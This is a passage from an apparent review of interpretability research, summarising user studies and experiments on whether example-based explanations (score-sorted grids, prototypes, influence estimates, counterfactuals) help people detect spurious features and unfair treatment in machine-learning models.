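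### A grid sorted by the model's score

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could work out what a network relied on by looking at a varied collection of its outputs. The study used computer-generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In a narrow range between these positions, the legs don't indicate which animal is pictured.

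The researchers planted two more signals. Blue animals were more likely to be Peekies and red ones Stretchies, but mainly where the legs were ambiguous. The blocks tended to be cubes on clear Peekies and rounder on clear Stretchies, but their shape didn't help classify the ambiguous animals. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

A network may ignore a signal in its training data, so the researchers also measured what this one used. They changed one attribute of a picture at a time and recorded the change in the network's score. Moving the legs flipped the prediction in 41.7 per cent of pictures, changing the colour in 7.1 per cent and changing the shape in 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent and bending the animal flipped 3.6 per cent, so flips alone hardly separate shape from the attributes that should not matter. The direction of the score changes does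 separate them, since a linear fit to the change in shape explained 31 per cent of the variation in the change in score, compared with less than 1 per cent for background or bending and 75 per cent for colour.

For an earlier pilot, reported in *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) wanted animals that nobody had opinions about, and a signal strong enough for a network to use but subtle enough for many people to miss. They showed 30 people 150 pictures, and 43 per cent noticed that colour mattered. The researchers cut the display to 50 pictures for the main study because people's attention had proved limited.

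The 50 pictures formed a grid of ten rows and five columns. The columns ran from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. Two other groups also saw 50 pictures each. One got counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network's score to move. The other got concepts extracted from the network's internal activity, each illustrated by rows of five pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

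Participants watched three instruction videos, passed comprehension tests, and then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed data from 192, after removing those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

| Attribute | Network relied on it | Grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
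| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw the grid clearly did better than people who saw the concepts, who did worse than they would have by guessing. The grid worked about as well as the counterfactual images, and the difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance. The researchers removed 9 of the 80 people who saw the grid, but 18 who saw counterfactual images and 21 who saw concepts. If anything, these comparisons understate how well the grid did, because the harder displays probably lost more of the people who had struggled with them.

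The group shown concepts did poorly even though it saw as many pictures as the others, which also shows that many pictures are not enough. The concepts' rows were sorted by something inside the network that participants found hard to interpret, and the highlights often covered the whole animal. The grid, by contrast, let anyone compare the left side with the right and see what differed.

### Why people missed the colour

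Colour was the bias people missed most. In the main study, 41 per cent of those who saw the grid failed to mark colour as relevant, even though the grid showed 50 sorted pictures and the question mentioned colour. In a preliminary study with the same kind of grid, 51 per cent of 43 people missed it. People in the main study were not simply guessing, since 59 per cent called colour relevant and only 30 per cent called posture relevant.

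One reason, based on the written answers, is that some people expected a relevant feature to hold in every picture. One wrote, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most who reasoned this way missed the bias. Others accepted that a relevant feature might hold only in most pictures, which helped them deal with the exceptions.

Tendencies are hard to see in a small number of pictures. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pictures in one outer column show blue animals, and 30 per cent in the other. With ten pictures in each column, the first will have at least four more blue animals than the second about 61 per cent of the time. If colour were evenly mixed in both, a gap that large in the same direction would appear about 6 per cent of the time. With three pictures in each column, the clearest possible result, three blue animals against none, would appear only 12 per cent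 of the time. Ten pictures a side are much better than three, but they still leave plenty of room for error.

The layout may have added to the problem. Participants paid most attention to the outer columns and the middle one. Pictures in the outer columns, where the colours were more evenly mixed, would mostly have had clear leg positions. The network used colour most when the leg positions were ambiguous, so the evidence was probably concentrated among pictures that looked confusing anyway. An overseer who studies only a model's most confident outputs could miss any feature that the model uses to decide unclear cases.

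The network relied more on colour than on shape, yet 93 per cent of participants identified shape as relevant and only 59 per cent identified colour. A grid sorted by score shows which features correlate with the output. Block shape correlated with leg position in the clear cases, so it would have looked relevant even if the network had not used it. Sixt and colleagues tested only one network, which did use shape to some extent, so the 93 per cent counts as success. If they had tested a second network that was given the same pictures but did not use shape, many of the same people might have wrongly concluded that it did.

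In principle, counterfactual images separate these things better because they show what changes the network's score. All 62 people who saw them found the leg position, and 82 per cent found the colour. But the generated pictures also changed the background very slightly, and of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. The grid used only original pictures, so it couldn't create this kind of false clue.

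The task was also easier than real oversight because the questionnaire named all five attributes, so participants didn't have to think of "colour" themselves. And spotting a bias may not be enough to make people reject the model. In pilot studies, people called a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, which is why the main study didn't ask about deployment.

### Looking through every prototype

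Even a well-designed grid shows only a sample of cases, so a rare feature may not appear in it. Prototype networks offer a way to avoid this problem. A ProtoPNet computes its scores only from its prototypes, so a spurious feature can affect an output only if some prototype responds to it. An overseer who looked through all the prototypes and read them correctly could find the feature without happening to choose an input that contains it.

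Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that when a person rejects a prototype because it shows a blue square, the objection applies wherever a blue square appears, whereas marking the irrelevant pixels in one photograph applies only to that photograph. In their method, ProtoPDebug, a person looks at each prototype alongside the training images that match it best and marks the bad prototypes. The network is then retrained with a penalty for learning anything similar to them, and the cycle repeats until the person has no more complaints.

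The later version of *Concept-level Debugging* includes an experiment with lay people on photographs of birds. The researchers picked five species for which the network depended heavily on the background. In each round, a new group of ten people looked at highlighted patches, in up to five images per prototype, and were asked whether the patch covered part of the bird or only the background.

| Round | Patches shown | Patches judged to be background |
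|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 |
| Second | 74 | 6 |
| Third | 78 | 3 |

People took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96 per cent of the time. The network also improved, with its average F1 score on the five species rising from 0.56 to 0.69. The F1 score combines missed birds and false identifications into a number between 0 and 1.

In the first round, the network had learned to identify two species by tree branches and another by the sky. After the corrections it mostly stopped using these, but it began to identify one species by the sea. A network corrected for one shortcut may learn another that predicts the label nearly as well, so an overseer needs to check the model again after correcting it.

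The experiment is limited evidence, though, that people can catch wrong reasons. The researchers had already found the species with the problem by swapping backgrounds between photographs, and had decided that background was a bad reason. Participants only had to tell a bird from the sky. They didn't need to know that the patches came from a model or what the model did with them.

The same paper applies the method to chest X-rays, where a COVID-19 classifier had learned to use marks and artefacts from how the images were made. This time the researchers did the marking themselves, and the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. They marked only obvious faults, such as patches outside the body or on the elbows, and say that a domain expert could judge which parts of the lungs matter. The 96 per cent agreement on birds is weak evidence of how well people would make that judgement.

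### Removing coloured patches from 1,509 prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues gave people a whole model to correct. The researchers pasted coloured squares onto the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left another 100 species unchanged. They then trained a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes, some of which showed little besides a square. Their tool, Proto-RSet, computes in advance many ways to weight the same prototypes with similar accuracy. When someone removes a prototype, the tool picks a weighting that doesn't use it, usually within seconds.

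Thirty-one lay people used the tool to try to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. They removed an average of 80.8 (standard deviation 44.6) in about 34 minutes. The paper describes all of these as confounded prototypes. But according to its appendix, the researchers had looked through the model themselves and found only 27 clear cases, in which the whole patch was a square and so were the three training patches most similar to it.

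The paper doesn't report how many of the 27 the average participant found, or how many sound prototypes the average participant removed. The rules for payment do set some limits:

- Each of the 31 found at least three of the 27, since the researchers rejected anyone who found fewer.
- Each removed at most two prototypes from photographs without a square, for the same reason.
- Four people earned a bonus for finding all the errors within half an hour.

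Even if everyone had found all 27 prototypes on the list, the average participant would have removed about 54 others. At most two of these came from photographs without a square, so about 52 came from photographs with one. Some probably showed a square along with a bit of bird, and removing those could be reasonable. Others may have shown good parts of a bird. The published averages don't separate these two kinds.

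The researchers looked more closely at one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. They marked some of this person's removals as mistakes. Using a looser standard than for the 27, they also found seven prototypes still in the model that mostly covered a square, so the participant had left part of the flaw in place.

The average of 80.8 also excludes 20 of the 51 people who finished the task. The researchers rejected them for missing nearly all the clear cases or removing too many prototypes from photographs without squares. Some may have rushed for the money, but the test was fairly lenient, and the instructions had told them exactly what to look for. The study is good evidence that many lay people can find a flaw they have been told about among a model's prototypes, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have suspected the squares unprompted.

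Participants would not have noticed mistakes from the model's accuracy either. After their removals, its accuracy on photographs without squares fell by half a percentage point on average. Proto-RSet is designed to keep accuracy nearly constant whichever prototypes a person removes, so accuracy could stay high even after a careless clean-up.

In a second demonstration, the researchers inspected a skin cancer network in which they had not planted anything. It had only 21 distinct prototypes, and ten of them either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. The researchers removed nine, and accuracy on new images rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The tool displayed a warning that removing the tenth, which also seemed to show the wrong thing, would cause a serious loss. They removed it anyway, and accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. There was no independent check that this prototype was a wrong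 reason, but an overseer looking at one patient's image would have had little chance of learning how much the model depended on it.

### Contrast, coverage and the whole model

The grid worked mainly through contrast, since another 50 pictures in a less readable order did far worse. Physicians who compared neighbours of different types also benefited from contrast, although they were looking at only one beat. A display for a single case can therefore get some of this benefit fairly easily if it includes similar cases for which the model gave a different output.

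Grouping failures without successes to compare them with is less reliable. Some tools search for groups of similar images on which a model does badly and leave people to work out what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested such tools with users and found that people formed different hypotheses from the same group. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly across all images that fitted it. A reviewer who sees a dozen misread X-rays with a dark border could easily blame the border. To check, the reviewer would need to look for X-rays with a dark border that the model had read correctly.

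The full list of prototypes adds coverage, but reviewing it takes a long time. At six seconds per image, viewing one image for each of 1,509 prototypes would take two and a half hours, and viewing five for each would take more than twelve. The participants who cleaned up the bird model averaged about 1.3 seconds per prototype, which may be enough to spot a bright square but surely not a subtle fault. Most models also have no such list, so the overseer has to rely on a sample, and a grid of 50 pictures is as likely to miss a rare feature as 50 separate explanations.

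In more recent work, software compares the images. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* is instructed to look at a range of images with their scores before it proposes a bias, and then to write a one-sentence summary, such as that a dog classifier prefers white dogs. *DEXTER* (2025) also turns an image classifier's behaviour into a written report. In its user study, 100 online workers rated how well such reports reflected the presence or absence of bias, using classifiers trained with and without a gender bias. A sentence about white dogs is much easier to act on than a grid of images. But a person who gets only the sentence has to trust the software's choice and interpretation of the images, so it would help to see some of the images of white and brown dogs with their scores.

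## Whether the examples shown reflect what the model used

If the model treats the examples as similar and they all have a tag, an overseer can infer that the model probably relies on the tag. This works only if the method chooses examples by the similarity that the model itself uses, and the overseer notices the shared feature that made them similar. If the search ignores the tag, it can return an untagged hand with matching bones, and the overseer has no shared tag to notice. Even when the search uses the model's similarity, the examples can mislead if the shared feature is hard to see, because the overseer will settle on some other resemblance.

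### Prototypes that match for an invisible reason

ProtoPNet computes its class scores from the same similarities that it displays, so there is little doubt about how it chose its examples. It is less clear whether people can see why the examples match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise, the person would have to interpret the lists of numbers used to compute the similarity score, which are the output of an ordinary convolutional network.

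The researchers then broke this match using JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller but leaves faint artefacts. They compressed the training photographs of 100 bird species, chosen at random from 200, and left the rest alone, so the artefacts became a spurious feature. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the photographs came from two sources. Three ProtoPNets trained on these photographs classified 80 to 82 per cent of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent when none were. Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

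The explanations gave no useful sign of this. In the paper's examples, the network matched part of a compressed photograph with a sensible-looking prototype and gave the match a high score. When the researchers used the uncompressed photograph, which looks almost the same to a person, the score dropped sharply and other prototypes ranked highest. The paper shows these drops only for selected photographs and gives no average, and it had no human participants. But judging by the accuracy figures, the networks almost certainly relied on the artefacts, and a reviewer who saw only compressed photographs would have had no reason to suspect it. Looking through every prototype wouldn't help either, because each would still look like a piece of a bird.

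In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately added noise too faint for people to see, so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach. This moved at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to the wrong place in 99.5 per cent of 200 correctly classified photographs with one network and 93 per cent with another. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

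Dealing with the artefacts reduced accuracy much less. When the researchers compressed a random half of all training photographs, accuracy was between 75 and 78 per cent whether or not the test photographs were compressed. Some of the few points lost had presumably come from the shortcut. But somebody has to think of compression before they can use this remedy.

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues directly compared people's similarity judgments with the models'. Participants rated how similar each displayed match looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable across photographs, so the researchers used rank correlations, with a negative value indicating agreement. These were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant.

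HIVE shows a clear gap for ProtoTree but does not settle whether there is one for ProtoPNet. The reported p-values for ProtoPNet, 0.49 and 0.12, are what one would get from only ten data points, too few to distinguish even fairly good agreement from chance.

### Newer prototypes

Some recent methods try to base a model's measure of similarity on the parts that people see in an image. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts with an image model trained without labels and trains a dictionary of 1,024 visual concepts on top of it. Each small region of an image gets exactly one concept, and an image can use at most 16. A separate code records how each concept looks in that image, such as the type of wheel for the concept "wheel".

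In the user study, 120 people looked at prototypes and matched each one to one of four regions in a new image. They were right 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, compared with 60 per cent for PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network, and 53 per cent for CFM, whose concepts are linked to words. Guessing would give 25 per cent. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the concept, they recognised it about 59 per cent of the time with DisParQ. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent of the three.

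This is progress on seeing what a prototype stands for, but it is less clear that it helps people see what the model used. When the researchers removed the codes for appearance and kept only the concepts, a simple classifier trained on the result lost 12.2 points of accuracy. Much of the useful information was therefore in how a part looked, and a viewer can't tell from a row of heads which aspect of them mattered. Something like a compression artefact could plausibly end up in the appearance codes. Pardyl and colleagues warn that visually coherent concepts may also encode spurious correlations.

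DisParQ also allows a more direct check, which is to delete one concept from an image's description and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. In the examples reported, the four most important concepts accounted for 56 to 100 per cent of the total fall. This shows that the output depended on, say, the region labelled "head", even if nobody can tell what about the head mattered.

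*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images instead of real examples, for cases where privacy rules out showing the training data. An image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one channel of a classifier. Given one explanation built from the classes that activated the channels most and another built from random classes, participants picked the right one 73 per cent of the time on ImageNet. The paper reports 57 per cent for EPIC, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, and 59 per cent for a third method. It doesn't report how many people took part, and its figure for EPIC matches the one in the original EPIC study, so the comparison may be between different groups of people.

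Generated examples also create a new problem with faithfulness. ProDG leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that the pictures are faithful. It starts each picture from the name of a class and penalises changes that move it far from that start. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator also can't draw what it never learned. If a network relies on a particular hospital's tag, the generator might produce ordinary hands without the tag.

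### How far to trust influence estimates

With influential training examples, a more basic doubt is whether the list is correct. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, checked estimates of influence against retraining. For a given test image, they took the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence, left each one out in turn, trained the network a little further and recorded how the loss on the test image changed. They then correlated these changes with the estimates.

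For a network with only 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 on the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it was 0.22. On small colour photographs, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. An overseer mostly sees typical cases, so 0.09 may be the more relevant figure. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

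Basu and colleagues give several reasons. A deep network's loss has many low points, not the single one the formula assumes, and retraining may end in a different one. The formula also extrapolates from the network's current parameters, which becomes inaccurate sooner in deeper networks because their loss is more sharply curved. Large networks also require an approximation of H⁻¹, which adds error. Regularization, a penalty on large parameters, can help a great deal. In one tiny network, the rank correlation was 0.97 with it and 0.51 without it.

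Retraining is also an unreliable way to check influence estimates. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, and leaving out one of them may hardly change the model. When Basu and colleagues trained their network for longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Changes of that size can hide the effect of a single example. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

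Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources. Three are differences in what one asks:

- Retraining may start from scratch, while the influence formula describes small changes around the finished network.
- Practitioners add a damping term to make H invertible, which has the effect of keeping the parameters near their present values.
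- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also measures the effect of training for longer.

The other two are calculation errors, one from treating the change as linear and one from approximating H⁻¹. Across the networks tested, the three differences in the question accounted for most of the disagreement.

They then defined the question that the estimates do answer, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters θ that minimise

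(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(x) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ is the finished network's parameters and f is its output. The first term penalises changes in the outputs on the N training examples, measured by Dᵢ. The middle term pushes the network to fit training example x worse, by an amount that depends on ε, and the last term penalises changes to the parameters. The PBRF shows what happens if the finished network has to unlearn one example while otherwise staying as it is.

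The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with each way of measuring the change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits. The last column compares only the order of the examples.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished network | PBRF | PBRF, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
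| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The researchers deleted only 20 training examples per network, so the exact values in the first two columns mean little. But the difference between those columns and the PBRF is far too large to be due to chance. The ranks are less impressive for some networks, and an overseer who sees the top three examples depends on the ranks.

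Asking about the finished network is probably better for catching wrong reasons anyway. Suppose 2,000 X-rays in the training data carry the hospital tag. If someone deletes one and retrains, the network will learn the tag from the other 1,999, and the deleted X-ray will seem to have had almost no influence. An overseer wants to know what the current network relies on, not whether it would have learned the same thing without one X-ray. Still, Bae and colleagues tested the PBRF on tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which is quite different from showing a person which feature the network used.

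Later work has largely accepted this change of question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for much larger models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped estimate as the exact influence on a different object, not as an approximation to the original one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy.

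The calculation has also improved. In their 2025 review, Zhu and Cangelosi compare two ways to approximate the product with H⁻¹. LiSSA, the older one, can need thousands of steps. EK-FAC splits the table into one block per layer and builds each block from two much smaller tables. They expect EK-FAC to be considerably more accurate for large models. They also describe SOURCE, a 2024 method that takes more of the training process into account. But they still consider accuracy in deep networks an open challenge, and a better approximation can't remove the gaps that come from estimating a different quantity.

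Wei and colleagues compared several estimates with sensitivity to further training, averaged over the random order of the training data. The simplest methods compare the gradients of two cases and leave out H. Their estimates agreed well with the measured sensitivity at first, but less well as the further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never agreed as well as the simple methods did at their best. The more elaborate formula is therefore not always the safer choice for an overseer.

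This affects how to read the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which influential examples lowered participants' ratings of sound and flawed models alike. The researchers computed influence on a simpler stand-in for each network. Participants could detect the flaw only if the stand-in relied on the same signal as the network and the influence estimates ranked revealing images at the top. The result is good evidence about that method as a whole, but it doesn't show how people would respond to examples that more faithfully reflected what the network used.

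### The interpretability illusion

Examples can also illustrate a single unit inside a model, as EPIC's do for each channel. The images are faithful in that they produce the unit's strongest activations, but the unit may be responding to something other than what they visibly share.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this problem when they tried to interpret BERT, the early language model that Han and colleagues used. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and listed the ten sentences from each collection that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.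 Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets picked at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a particular role, since arbitrary mixtures produce patterns just as often.

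Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest out in a given direction differs between collections. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, who reported anywhere from about one pattern for every two sets to more than three for every two.

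Some neurons do seem to track something general. In all four collections, about 2 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs did. But a list of the top ten sentences is a bad way to find out which neurons track something general.

The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which could also help with spurious features. For example, if a channel responds to the hospital tag, its top images in the original data would all be tagged hands of young children, and a reviewer might well label the channel "young hands". At a hospital that tags everyone, the top images would include tagged adult hands. A reviewer who saw both sets together would easily notice that the tag is what they have in common.

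### Whether faithfulness matters if people catch errors

One could object that whether an explanation reflects what the model used matters little in practice, as long as it helps people reject wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' neighbours and Ford and Keane's typical digits both exposed errors better than the alternatives, although neither revealed much about what the model had used.

The objection is largely right when the overseer is trying to catch wrong answers. The overseer then needs information about the task, and useful examples can come from any source. A textbook page of hands at different ages could help a reviewer notice that a hand is too old for "pre-puberty", even though the textbook has no connection to the network.

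Wrong reasons are different, because the overseer needs information about this particular model. Let E stand for the examples on the screen. By Bayes' rule, seeing them should multiply the odds that the model is flawed by

P(E | the model is flawed) / P(E | the model is sound)

A search on raw pixels returns the same examples whether the model relies on the right reasons or the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. Such examples give an overseer no grounds for feeling reassured or for suspecting this model in particular.

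Unfaithful examples can still help indirectly, by showing what is in the training data. If every young hand in the examples has a tag, a reviewer may realise that any network trained on these X-rays could have learned to use the tag. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to a network that ignores the tag.

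## Whether examples expose unfair treatment of groups

Once radiologists notice a hospital tag, they will all agree that a network shouldn't use it to judge age. Race and sex, by contrast, often appear openly in a person's profile, so an overseer hardly needs help to think of them, but people disagree about whether a model may use them. A model can also treat groups unequally without having race or sex among its inputs if it relies on a proxy, which is a feature that correlates with the group, such as a postcode or a college.

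"Unfair" also has several meanings. Individual fairness requires that two people who differ only in their group get the same output. Group fairness compares outcomes across whole groups, for example the shares of men and women whose loans a model approves. Examples seem better suited to individual fairness, because testing it means comparing two cases.

### A model that predicts reoffending

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations affect people's judgments of fairness. They used records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, a dataset known for racial bias. Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. It used a defendant's race, age, seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions to predict whether the defendant would reoffend.

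The researchers trained one version on the raw records and another on records altered to reduce the bias. The weight on being African American fell from 0.177 to −0.036, while accuracy stayed at about 67 per cent. They recruited 160 online workers, each of whom saw one version of the model with one of four styles of explanation:

| Style | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Influence | The weight of every feature, as rows of plus and minus signs |
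| Demographic | For each feature, how many people in the training data with a given value had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant's features that would flip the prediction |
| Case-based | The share of identical training cases with the predicted outcome, or the nearest case if none was identical |

Each participant judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 whether the way the software made each prediction was fair. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have flipped the raw model's prediction. The test data contained 23 such defendants and 992 whose prediction did not depend on race. Because the model's weight for race was 0.177, changing race could flip only borderline predictions, those with confidence below 1/(1 + e^−0.177), or about 54 per cent.

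People in Dodge and colleagues' study rated the raw model as less fair than the corrected one, so they noticed some of the model-wide unfairness. The researchers don't single out any explanation style as better at exposing it. The study had no group without explanations, and the profiles listed race, so some people might have noticed the problem without an explanation.

The explanation style mattered more when the model treated similar people unequally. People gave lower ratings when the prediction depended on race, and ratings dropped more with the sensitivity and case-based styles than with the two styles that described the whole model. The evidence is stronger for the sensitivity style (p = 0.02 against the influence style) than for the case-based style (p = 0.07).

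The sensitivity style made the problem explicit, for example by showing that a defendant named Nolan would have got the opposite prediction if he had been "Caucasian". The case-based style couldn't do this because its search usually found training cases identical to the defendant in every feature, including race. People therefore didn't see how the model treated an otherwise identical defendant of the other race.

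Participants did see the percentage of identical cases that had the predicted outcome, which was often low. For 24 per cent of the test data, it was between 45 and 55 per cent. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. A borderline prediction that had nothing to do with race could easily have drawn the same complaint. The lower ratings may therefore show that people noticed weak support for the prediction rather than racial bias.

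Participants' prior attitudes strongly affected their fairness ratings. About a third considered using race to predict crime fair or neutral, and this group did not rate the raw model as less fair than the corrected one. The sensitivity style was better at exposing the raw model's race-dependent predictions, but this advantage was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for these attitudes. They arrived at that analysis by dropping non-significant terms, so it needs confirming. People who trusted machine learning in general gave especially high ratings when they saw one of the two styles that described the whole model.

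A fairness rating thus depends on both whether someone noticed that the model uses race and whether they object to it. Someone who reads that Nolan's race decided his prediction and then rates it as fair knows that the model used race but doesn't object. To measure detection, researchers would have to ask participants separately what information the model used.

### Disliking the explanation

Case-based explanations also got somewhat lower fairness ratings overall than the influence and demographic styles (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Examples may make people more alert to bias, or people may simply dislike being judged by comparison with others.

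Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, give good reason to suspect the latter. They wrote fictional decisions, all unfavourable to the person, about matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. In one, a driver named Sarah does not qualify for the cheapest insurance rate. The case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with a similar record who had an accident within a year.

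Among 325 people who each saw only one style of explanation, the style mostly made no difference to how just they found the decisions. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. They rated the case-based style lower than the sensitivity style on whether the process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate. For loans, they also rated it lower on whether the person deserved the outcome.

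Nineteen people who discussed such decisions in a laboratory gave some of the reasons. One objected that Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would also do badly. That is a sensible objection to judging one person by another, but a real model would have learned from thousands of people, and Joel would only be an illustration. Binns and colleagues didn't use a model, so there was no model bias for participants to detect.

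If a style of explanation lowers people's ratings of fair and unfair models equally, people dislike the style, but it doesn't help them tell the models apart. This may have happened with the influential examples in the dog-breed study.

### A matched pair

An overseer could learn more from a matched pair, meaning two people who are alike in everything except their group, with the model's output for each. Suppose a bank's model computes a score from income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

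score = income − 0.5 × debt − 0.4 if the applicant is a woman

It approves a loan if the score is at least 2.5. A woman with an income of $40,000 and debts of $24,000 scores 4 − 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.4, so the model refuses her. The bank's records contain three similar people:

| Past applicant | Income | Debt | Score and output | Distance, sex counted | Distance, sex ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $39,000 | $24,000 | 2.3, refuse | 0.1 | 0.1 |
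| Woman | $40,000 | $28,000 | 2.2, refuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Man | $40,000 | $24,000 | 2.8, approve | 0.4 | 0 |

The distances use the model's own weights. An ordinary search for the two nearest neighbours returns the two women. Both have similar finances and the model refused both, so the applicant's refusal looks consistent. The man, whose finances are identical to the applicant's, is only the third nearest, so the search leaves him out. A search limited to the predicted class would never return him, because the model approved him.

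A faithful search makes this unfair treatment harder for the overseer to notice, because the more the model penalises women, the further the search places the man from the woman. With the hospital tag, a faithful search helped because it returned a tagged hand whose bones plainly didn't match, but two women returned for a woman don't look odd. If half of all similar applicants are women, two neighbours drawn at random would both be women a quarter of the time.

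If the search ignores sex, the man appears at the top of the results, but the display must also show the model's output for him. Showing whether he repaid his loan would be less useful, because one person's repayment depends partly on luck.

Exact matches become rare as profiles get longer, and the closest man will usually differ in other ways too. Chen and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with neighbours of different genders. Good matches are also harder to find for small groups. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises the related concern that prototypes drawn mainly from a majority may be less informative for people in a minority.

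The bank could avoid the search by changing "woman" to "man" in the applicant's own profile and running the model again. This gives a perfect match and is the test behind the sensitivity style. But an overseer who saw only the decisions would still learn nothing from most such pairs. In the raw reoffending model, changing race flipped 23 of 1,015 predictions, so an overseer choosing defendants at random would need about 131 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one flip. Showing the scores would solve this. In the loan example, the two scores in every pair would differ by 0.4, even when the model approves or refuses both versions of the applicant.

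### When the group is hidden in a proxy

Changing an applicant's gender doesn't change a model's prediction if gender isn't one of its inputs. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared direct bias with bias through a proxy, using feature attributions instead of examples. They added invented genders and colleges to real loan records so that women were more often late in repaying, and trained logistic regressions with either gender or college as an input. College served as a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

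The study analysed data from 350 people, who judged whether applicants would repay on time. Everyone saw the model's predictions, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Among the first ten applicants, the model predicted timely repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

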